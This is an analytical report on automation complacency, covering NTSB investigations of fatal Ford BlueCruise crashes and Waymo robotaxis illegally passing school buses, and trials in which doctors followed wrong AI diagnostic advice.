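The first crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the limit, when it hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds. Another motorist had just changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He told police that he saw only "a black thing".

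Police found no signs that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. The Honda's driver probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3 grams per decilitre, which is nearly four times the level at which Texas law presumes impairment and can make some people unconscious. The NTSB could not establish why he had stopped, but thought alcohol might have contributed.

The second crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of a work zone, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, where the limit was 45. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his.

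The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that the Ford's driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash. The legal limit was 0.08, and cannabis may have impaired her further. A photograph the car took two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and AP reported in March 2026 that the case was still pending.

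Another car had swerved around the stopped vehicles just ahead of her, which left her less time to see them, though how much less is unknown. The Ford's sensors registered the Elantra as a stationary object only 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest possible confidence. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

The San Antonio crash is the better evidence about automation because the driver was sober, knew the system and had driven the car for more than 11,000 miles. The driver in the other crash was drunk, holding a phone and speeding through a work zone at three in the morning, and might well have crashed an ordinary car.

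### How a glance reset the timer

The Mach-E has a camera on the steering column that tracks the driver's eyes and head. If the driver looks away from the road for five straight seconds, the car shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver still does not look back at the road, the warnings become more urgent and the car eventually brakes. But the timer reset whenever the camera detected a look at the road, even one lasting only 0.2 seconds.

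The San Antonio driver received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He received none in the last five seconds, the period for which the NTSB recovered the camera's record of where he was looking.

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Distraction timer |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | Reaches 1.4 seconds |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | Resets |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | Reaches 1.6 seconds |
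| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | Resets |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | Reaches 1.0 second |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | Resets |

The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, while the car covered about 440 feet. The timer never reached a third of the time needed to trigger a warning, and the system recorded him as attentive. None of his looks at the screen exceeded the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends for the design of in-car displays. The danger came from repeated looks at the screen with only brief looks at the road between them, the longest lasting 0.4 seconds. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, drivers who had just looked back at the road took an average of 1.5 seconds or more to respond to a hazard.

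A driver could in principle look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this for the whole journey, with their eyes off the road 96% of the time, and never get a warning. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, is stricter. To earn its top ratings, a car must warn the driver after a single look away of more than three seconds, and also when shorter looks away add up to ten seconds within 30 seconds. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. If the San Antonio driver had kept repeating the pattern of his last five seconds, a system built to this standard would have warned him after about 12 seconds, while Ford's would never have warned him.

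### A phone in the line of sight

In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash. Investigators suspected she had been looking at her phone. In November 2024 they tested this in a parked Mach-E at a Ford facility. A man sat as she had and held a phone where she appeared to have held hers. They asked him to look at several points and noted how the system classified each look.

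| Where he looked | No phone | Phone held sideways | Phone held upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the phone, or at the top of the wheel if he had no phone | Off the road | On the road | On the road |
| Through the lower windscreen | On the road | On the road | On the road |
| Just below the windscreen | Off the road | Off the road on the right, alternating on the left | Off the road |

The system could distinguish between looking at the windscreen and looking at the dashboard just below it, so it was tracking his gaze fairly well. But the camera faces the driver and could not see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen, so anyone looking at a phone held there appeared to be looking at the road. The test used one man in a stationary car, slightly taller than the driver he was standing in for, so it shows that the system could make this error but not how often it does. It also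 shows that the driver could have used her phone without setting off a warning.

Both flaws come from the design assumption that a driver whose eyes point forwards is watching the road. A camera can measure where someone is looking, but attention has to be inferred. The Mach-E's camera also could not detect drowsiness or drunkenness.

### Speed, braking and Ford's reply

The NTSB found several other weaknesses in the design. Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, although neither of these drivers had. The car also had a version of cruise control that reads speed limits and adjusts to them, but BlueCruise did not require drivers to use it, and they could set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. In the Philadelphia work zone, that would have allowed 65 mph. The Ford was going faster than that, so investigators inferred that the feature was off, but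 they could not be certain because the car kept no record of the setting. BlueCruise treated the work zone like any other stretch of highway because the lanes were still wide enough.

At a lower speed, the driver would have had more time to react and the emergency braking would have been more likely to work. An attentive driver would have had up to 7.9 seconds to see the Elantra at 45 mph, compared with about five at the Ford's actual speed. From September 2029, a federal standard will require automatic braking in most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least to activate at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that the San Antonio car would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph if it had begun braking 146 feet away. In an injury study the NTSB used, the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and below 1%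 at 39 mph.

The Board asked Ford to:

- warn drivers whose short looks away add up over a longer period
- distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it
- time its warnings to keep drivers' eyes off the road as briefly as possible
- keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit speeding according to the road and what the system can handle.

The NTSB asked NHTSA to require similar driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, and asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for such systems. It also wanted better crash data, because Ford had learned of one of these crashes from an online forum and of the other from the NTSB itself.

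Ford said it would take the recommendations seriously, and pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. The company has also said throughout that BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system and does not replace the driver's attention, according to the CarComplaints article *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*. Boeing gave a similar answer after Asiana 214. Both companies were right that their equipment had worked as designed, but the NTSB was criticizing the design.

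Ford had some warning that drivers might misunderstand the system. In company research from 2018 and 2019, some test drivers stopped paying attention to the road or failed to respond to prompts to take over, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. In a trial of a rival system from General Motors, 80% of participants missed important cues that the automation had disengaged, Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. Ford says it then improved its own displays and messages, and that neither customer feedback nor its research has shown confusion since the launch. Clearer messages would probably not have helped in San Antonio, where the driver seems to have understood the system well. The NTSB also criticised carmakers' advertising. At the hearing, its chair, Jennifer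 Homendy, played a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat closes her eyes and pretends to conduct an orchestra, AP reported.

### Earlier crashes: Tempe and Tesla

Investigators had been finding for years that people supervising self-steering cars were not paying attention. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike BlueCruise, the car's automation was meant to handle the whole drive, with a paid operator ready to intervene. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not correctly predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking while its own software was driving. The operator was looking at her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

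The Board named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and inadequate measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Uber had removed the second employee from each car and rarely checked its video recordings of operators. The Tempe crash shows that people who are paid and trained to watch the automation may still fail to do so.

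Tesla's Autopilot, like BlueCruise, is partial automation. In the 2016 Williston crash, it monitored the driver's engagement by sensing force on the steering wheel. According to the NTSB, Autopilot steered for 37 minutes of that trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB also found overreliance on Autopilot in three later crashes. In January 2018, a Tesla hit a stationary fire truck in Culver City, California. That March, a driver who had been playing a game on his phone died in Mountain View, California. A year later, a driver died in Delray Beach, Florida, in a truck collision much like the one at Williston.

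In 2017 the Board asked six carmakers to find a better measure of attention than force on the wheel, and to prevent drivers from using automation on unsuitable roads. Ford was not one of the six because it did not yet sell such a system, but BlueCruise's camera and road restrictions do what the Board asked. The camera improves on a steering wheel sensor because it observes the driver's eyes directly. A driver can still pass its check without watching the road, just as Tesla drivers could pass the wheel sensor's check with an occasional tug.

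Drivers also adapt to these safeguards. Homendy's speech at the hearing, *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, cites a study in which drivers learned the sequence of warnings and used the gaps between them to do other things. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) conducted the study.

### Does "overreliance" explain anything?

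The NTSB has named overreliance in every crash of this kind that it has investigated, but some safety researchers doubt that the word explains much. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel used automation complacency as their main example of a "folk model", a familiar label that seems to explain an accident but only renames the outcome. They argued that such labels replace one broad term with another instead of breaking it down into things researchers can measure. They also argued that nobody can prove these labels wrong, because any missed hazard counts as evidence for them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant to cover.

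The first complaint can be made about the San Antonio findings. The NTSB defines overreliance as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations it was not designed for. Attributing the driver's failure to watch the road to overreliance is therefore nearly circular, because overreliance can itself mean failing to monitor the system.

In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended three concepts that Dekker and his co-authors had attacked: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, which is the closest of the three to overreliance. They argued that many experiments support these concepts, and that researchers can measure each one through behaviour, physiology or questionnaires, separately from whether the person succeeds at the task. A concept measured this way can turn out to be wrong. For example, Parasuraman, Molloy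 and Singh reported in 1993 that people busy with other tasks missed more automation failures when the automation had been consistently reliable than when its reliability had varied. If the two groups had done equally well, the result would have counted against complacency.

An experiment like that supports a claim about people in general, but it is harder to apply to one driver. Neville Moray pointed out that a missed signal does not prove someone checked too seldom, because even a person who checks as often as they should will miss some. Investigators need a standard for how much checking is enough, and a measurement to compare with it. In the San Antonio crash, the driver watched the road for only one of the last five seconds, which falls short of any reasonable standard. That measurement could not show that BlueCruise was the reason, since drivers of ordinary cars also stare at navigation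 screens. Investigators relied instead on studies the NTSB cites, which found that drivers look away for longer and use devices more when partial automation is on.

Parasuraman and his colleagues have the stronger general argument, because overreliance makes predictions that experiments can test. Dekker and Hollnagel's advice to start from what people did, instead of their supposed state of mind, is still useful to investigators. The NTSB's most practical findings came from doing that. For example, Ford can act on the finding that a 0.2-second glance reset the timer, whereas concluding that the driver was complacent mainly leads to telling drivers to concentrate.

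### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

IIHS found in 2017 that cars with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had about half as many rear-end crashes as cars with neither. There is much weaker evidence that partial automation, which adds continuous steering and speed control, prevents further crashes. In 2024 IIHS compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash avoidance features. After allowing for differences such as headlight quality, it found no reduction in crashes, and concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience.

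The study does not show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous. Its cars dated from 2013 to 2019, and none had a system like BlueCruise. Newer systems have better sensors and track the driver's eyes. But studies on real roads suggest that drivers do other things more often as automated steering improves.

Ford says its technology is safer than driving unassisted "if drivers pay attention", according to The Wall Street Journal, but keeping drivers attentive is the main problem. The company announced in late 2026 that customers had driven a billion hands-free miles, according to Dnistran's *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. A billion miles with few known deaths is somewhat reassuring. To use that figure as evidence of safety, Ford would need a complete count of crashes and a comparison with similar cars on the same highways, which are safer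 per mile than most roads.

### Open investigations and the Katy crash

NHTSA, which unlike the NTSB can order recalls, had three open investigations into BlueCruise on 31 March 2026, according to Shepardson's *Le NTSB met en cause le système d'aide à la conduite de Ford*. Homendy said at that day's hearing that the two crashes would have happened even with Ford's updated version. NHTSA has received more than 2,000 driver complaints about BlueCruise. Jacobs reports that Ford told the agency about three dozen of them involved crashes, nine in hands-free mode.

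Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 to add safeguards to Autopilot. Its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), still requires the driver to watch the road. According to AP, NHTSA had two large investigations of the system open in July 2026. One covered 3.2 million vehicles and concerned crashes in fog and other poor visibility where the system did not alert drivers to take over. It had reached the engineering analysis stage, which can lead to a recall. The other covered 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws.

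In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, crashed through the brick wall of a house and killed Martha Avila, who was 76. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, and the crash drew national attention as a possible failure of Tesla's automation. In July the NTSB reported that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the software. Calling the crash a software failure in June meant relying on the driver's word, and drivers can be wrong about what their cars were doing. The Philadelphia driver, for example, wrongly put her speed at no more than 64 mph. The NTSB's finding makes a software fault in the Katy crash much less likely, but it leaves open why the driver pressed the pedal and whether he misunderstood what the car would do.

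## Waymo and the school buses: a driverless car that asked a person and got the wrong answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. Its software sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, and the car waited for the answer. The assistant gave the wrong one, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. It hit nobody. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs cars that do all of the driving within set areas, so there was no driver on board whose attention could wander, as happened in the Ford BlueCruise crashes.

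### The stop on East Oltorf Street

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account that the Board may revise. On a clear, dry morning, the westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane of an undivided road with two through-lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were extended. The Waymo was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop.

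Three cars then passed between the bus and the Waymo, in the lane next to the bus. The Waymo's software sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the assistant replied "No", another car passed on the Waymo's right. The Waymo set off, and the car behind followed it past the bus.

Five other vehicles therefore passed the bus illegally at the same stop. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* (2026) cites a survey that put such violations at about 39.3 million a year in the United States. The other cars may also have contributed to the Waymo's mistake by blocking its cameras' view of the stop arms or by making it look as if the bus was not holding up traffic. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events and has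 not explained why the software was uncertain.

### What a remote assistant does

Remote assistance means giving information or advice to a driverless car from a distance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that assistants can watch live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what its software has detected, and can rewind the feeds. In most exchanges, the car sends a question and an assistant answers it. For example, a car that encounters an unusual arrangement of traffic cones may send a question about which lane they close. An assistant can also request that the car use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The software keeps control throughout and can reject the advice.

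In remote driving, by contrast, a person operates the car from elsewhere. Tesla's staff can do this at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo says it has never used remote drivers. Its nearest equivalent is a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. By February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

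Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Each assistant takes requests from a shared queue rather than watching particular cars, and usually spends a few seconds on a request before moving on to a different car. The assistant joins a scene partway through and has to understand it almost at once, as in the sudden handovers Bainbridge described.

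### How an answer can remove caution

Companies that use remote assistance have planned for assistants who fail to respond. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) tells Senator Markey that one of Aurora's driverless trucks would make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway, if the assistant did not answer. A wrong answer is harder to guard against because the software has no obvious sign that anything has failed.

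Waymo's main protection against bad advice is that the car can reject it. Waymo told the senator in its letter that the software refuses unsafe paths, citing a car that waited for a cyclist to pass before taking a route an assistant had suggested. That check works when the sensors can detect the danger. In Austin, the car asked for help because its software was uncertain about the signals, so it had little to check the answer against. If the lane ahead was clear, collision avoidance would not have kept the car stopped either. Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the industry's assurance that cars will ignore dangerous advice. That assurance may well hold for advice that would steer a car into something, but the answer in Austin only removed the car's reason for staying stopped.

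A bus's signals may still be active after an assistant answers "No", and some invented numbers show how likely that could be. Suppose the software gives a 90% probability that the signals are active, and assistants answer this kind of question correctly 95% of the time. In 1,000 such stops, the signals are active in 900, and assistants wrongly answer "No" in 45 of them. They correctly answer "No" in 95 of the other 100. The signals are therefore active in 45 of the 140 cases where the answer is "No", or about one in three. Waiting unnecessarily takes perhaps half a minute, and passing the bus could kill a child, so the car should stay where it is or get a second opinion. Assistants may be less accurate on such questions than on routine ones, because the software tends to send them scenes that are hard to interpret.

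The NTSB has not said how much weight Waymo's software gave the answer. The prompt was also ambiguous because it combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The published wording included no reminder that "No" might send the car past the bus.

### What is still unknown about the assistant

Investigators have not published what the assistant could see, whether the assistant rewound the video, or how long the assistant took to answer. Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or was looking at delayed images. A missing licence seems unlikely, because the assistants with foreign licences work in the Philippines and this one was in Novi, Michigan. Delay is also a weak explanation unless the connection was unusually bad, because Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its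 American centres and the stop arms were still out when the car passed.

Workload is harder to judge because Waymo treats how often its cars request help as a trade secret, and all seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose their rates. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for every hour that an assistant is on duty. Each assistant would handle about 34 requests an hour if a car needed an answer every 10 miles, or three or four if it needed one every 100 miles. Waymo says its software resolves most requests before an assistant answers.

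Waymo measures assistants by correctness and handling time, and removes anyone who makes a mistake from live work until they have retrained. Scoring people on speed could encourage hasty answers, though Waymo has not said how much weight it gives each measure. NHTSA had already asked about the assistants' part in these incidents before January. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, requested the criteria they used to decide whether a car could pass a stopped bus, and video of any incident involving them.

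### The recall, and the violations after it

By January, Waymo had already recalled its software to prevent its cars from passing school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the earlier fault to a feature meant to keep the cars from blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive it on to clear the road.

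Federal attention began with an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car that stopped at a side street on 22 September, then drove around the front of a bus and past children getting off. In Austin, the school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars that autumn. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

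Waymo installed a fix in every affected car between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The cars stayed in service. Austin's school district had asked the company to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and NHTSA asked in an email of 24 November whether it had done so (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). Waymo refused the request because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

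The district said that five of the 19 violations came in November, after a software update. If that update was the recall fix, some of those cars may not have received it yet. A delayed update cannot explain the violations in January. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's count had reached 23 by the end of that month, and *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (Talk1370, 2026) reports another violation on 25 March.

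Both federal investigations are still open. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its first evaluation with a recall query into 2,895 vehicles, which will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA wrote in its filing that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the fix, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Austin's figures, since 19 of the district's first 23 violations had happened by late November. NHTSA may have counted incidents that the district did not, or left out some that the district counted. The totals are confidential, according to the blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

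Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it. Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend more on witnesses. The NTSB plans to issue safety recommendations. Koopman (2026), in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in January.

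### The same error in every car

The fault in Waymo's software was in every car running that release, whereas a human driver who misunderstands the rule about school buses endangers only the people around one car. The company first learned of an incident on 22 September and finished installing the fix eight weeks later. Until then, the same error could happen wherever one of its cars met a stopped bus.

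Shared software also makes correction fast. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, far quicker than anyone could retrain 3,000 drivers. But an update removes only the causes that engineers have found. The recall fix stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of a bus's way. On 12 January the car moved after an assistant's answer, which was probably a different cause of the same violation. Even after confirming that they have removed a particular fault, engineers have to test the whole system, including the assistants, to know whether cars will now stay stopped for buses.

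Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks the violations are awkward for Waymo whether the behaviour was old or new. If it was old, the company had either missed it or failed to act. If it was new, Waymo had built much of its safety record with different software, and that record did not predict how the cars would behave around buses. Waymo's recall report supports the view that the behaviour was new. However, Atlanta's schools date their nine violations from May 2025, before the August release, so there may also have been an older problem.

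Koopman also observes that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. The comparison is harsh, because Waymo's fleet drives about as far as 15,000 average Americans. It is fairer as an argument about when to stop, since Waymo could have taken every car off the affected streets with one decision. It could also have narrowed its operating limits to exclude school pick-up times, or put safety drivers in the cars. Waymo did suspend freeway driving in 2026 over a fault involving construction zones, and began to resume it in June. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists greater use of remote assistance as part of the remedy for that fault, which makes the accuracy of the assistants' answers more important.

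### Cruise: a safety manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

A robotaxi can also make a bad situation worse without asking anyone. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, so it drove forward about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath, seriously injuring her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

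Pulling over is usually sensible, because a car stopped in traffic can cause a second crash or block an ambulance. School Bus Fleet reports that hundreds of Waymos stalled in intersections during a San Francisco blackout, and that a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to move one. Cruise's designers had assumed that the software would correctly identify what the car had hit. In both the Cruise case and the Austin school bus case, the car stopped and then moved again because of false information, which came from the car's own software in the first case and from a person in the second.

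On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. The girl reported minor injuries.

### The safety record as a whole

Waymo told Senator Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. In its published comparisons, the company counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with regulators and takes the human rate from police records for the same cities and similar roads. For less serious injuries, it adjusts for crashes that people never report to the police.

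Small flaws in the method could not explain a 90% difference. But Waymo did the analysis itself, and the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety features, so a sober driver in a new car would be a tougher comparison. The record is also too short to support strong conclusions about deaths. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause only one or two deaths, on average, over the same distance.

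Waymo also says that its software did better than a person could have in Santa Monica. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, and the company's model predicts that an attentive human would have hit her at 14 mph. The model compares drivers in the same situation, but a careful driver passing a queue of cars outside a school might already have been going more slowly. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

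The school bus violations don't appear in the crash statistics because none caused a crash. Waymo has said that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, while Koopman roughly estimates that their violation rate may be ten times worse. To settle this, researchers would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses each week, and in December 2025 NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

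## AI that helps doctors read images and make diagnoses

If a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software also failed to mark, the patient may not find out for a year or more, and nobody can prove that the radiologist would have seen it without the software. Harm from medical AI therefore shows up mainly in rates, such as the share of cancers that doctors find with and without AI. Researchers measure these rates in experiments, where they know the correct diagnosis and control the advice doctors see.

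Doctors in these experiments often follow wrong advice. Yet in a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than those working without it, and raised no more false alarms. The studies compared different things, which makes their results easier to reconcile.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, on a standard scale that runs from benign to probably malignant. They saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, gives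 the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. However, the gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it may also include how much right ones improved on the radiologists' unaided accuracy. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than software in clinical use makes, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't measure how often this happens at work.

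Experience gave fuller protection against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The numbers are small, but a 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, also found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

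Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers said it came from an AI or from a human expert. The problem may therefore have little to do with computers.

Another study is a test of complacency because the AI's error was failing to flag cancers. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Because this study measured the same readers without AI, it is better evidence of harm than the gap in the 2023 experiment. But it was small, and the researchers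 deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

### Language models with planted errors

A language model can explain its answers, and a fluent explanation may make an error harder to spot. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

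Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the answers. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Scores were lower with flawed advice even though consulting the model was voluntary. About 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

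The gap in scores between the two groups can reflect missing help from the AI as well as automation bias. A doctor who spotted a planted error and ignored it still went without the help that doctors in the other group received on the same case. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap as a sign of stronger automation bias, but the trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot separate the two effects. It also had no untrained group, so it shows that training did not prevent the errors, but not whether training reduced them.

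A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a way to reduce this bias. All 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and three of its recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers based these ratings on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

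Both groups in this trial received flawed advice, so the difference between them is a cleaner measure of the warnings' effect. The trial cannot show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light caused that difference. The warnings might also be less useful against errors that ChatGPT makes by itself. Researchers wrote the errors used in the trial, and the other three models had no particular reason to share them, but different models may make some of the same mistakes on their own. The light could then be green beside a wrong answer, which could make a doctor more confident in it.

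### When the errors are the AI's own

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer from a language model that cited medical literature. They left the model's natural errors in place. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after doctors saw the model's answers. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

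These totals depend on how often the doctor and the model disagreed and how readily doctors deferred to the model. In 171 decisions, the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right, and doctors adopted the model's answer 64% of the time. In another 48, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, and doctors gave up their correct answer 35% of the time. At those rates, the model would do more harm than good only if the second kind of case were more than about 1.8 times as common as the first.

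Doctors were more willing to accept the model's advice, whether good or bad, when it came with citations. When the model was wrong and a doctor thought none of its citations supported its answer, the doctor kept a correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 when the doctor thought at least one did. Relying on citations was generally sensible, since the model was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. However, the study did not assign citations at random, and a doctor who already leaned towards the model's answer may have been more likely to see support for it.

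A more accurate AI has fewer chances to mislead anyone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same lung samples with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. The pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these, but in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate the problem. In the other 12, about one in 440 of all observations, the diagnosis changed from right to wrong.

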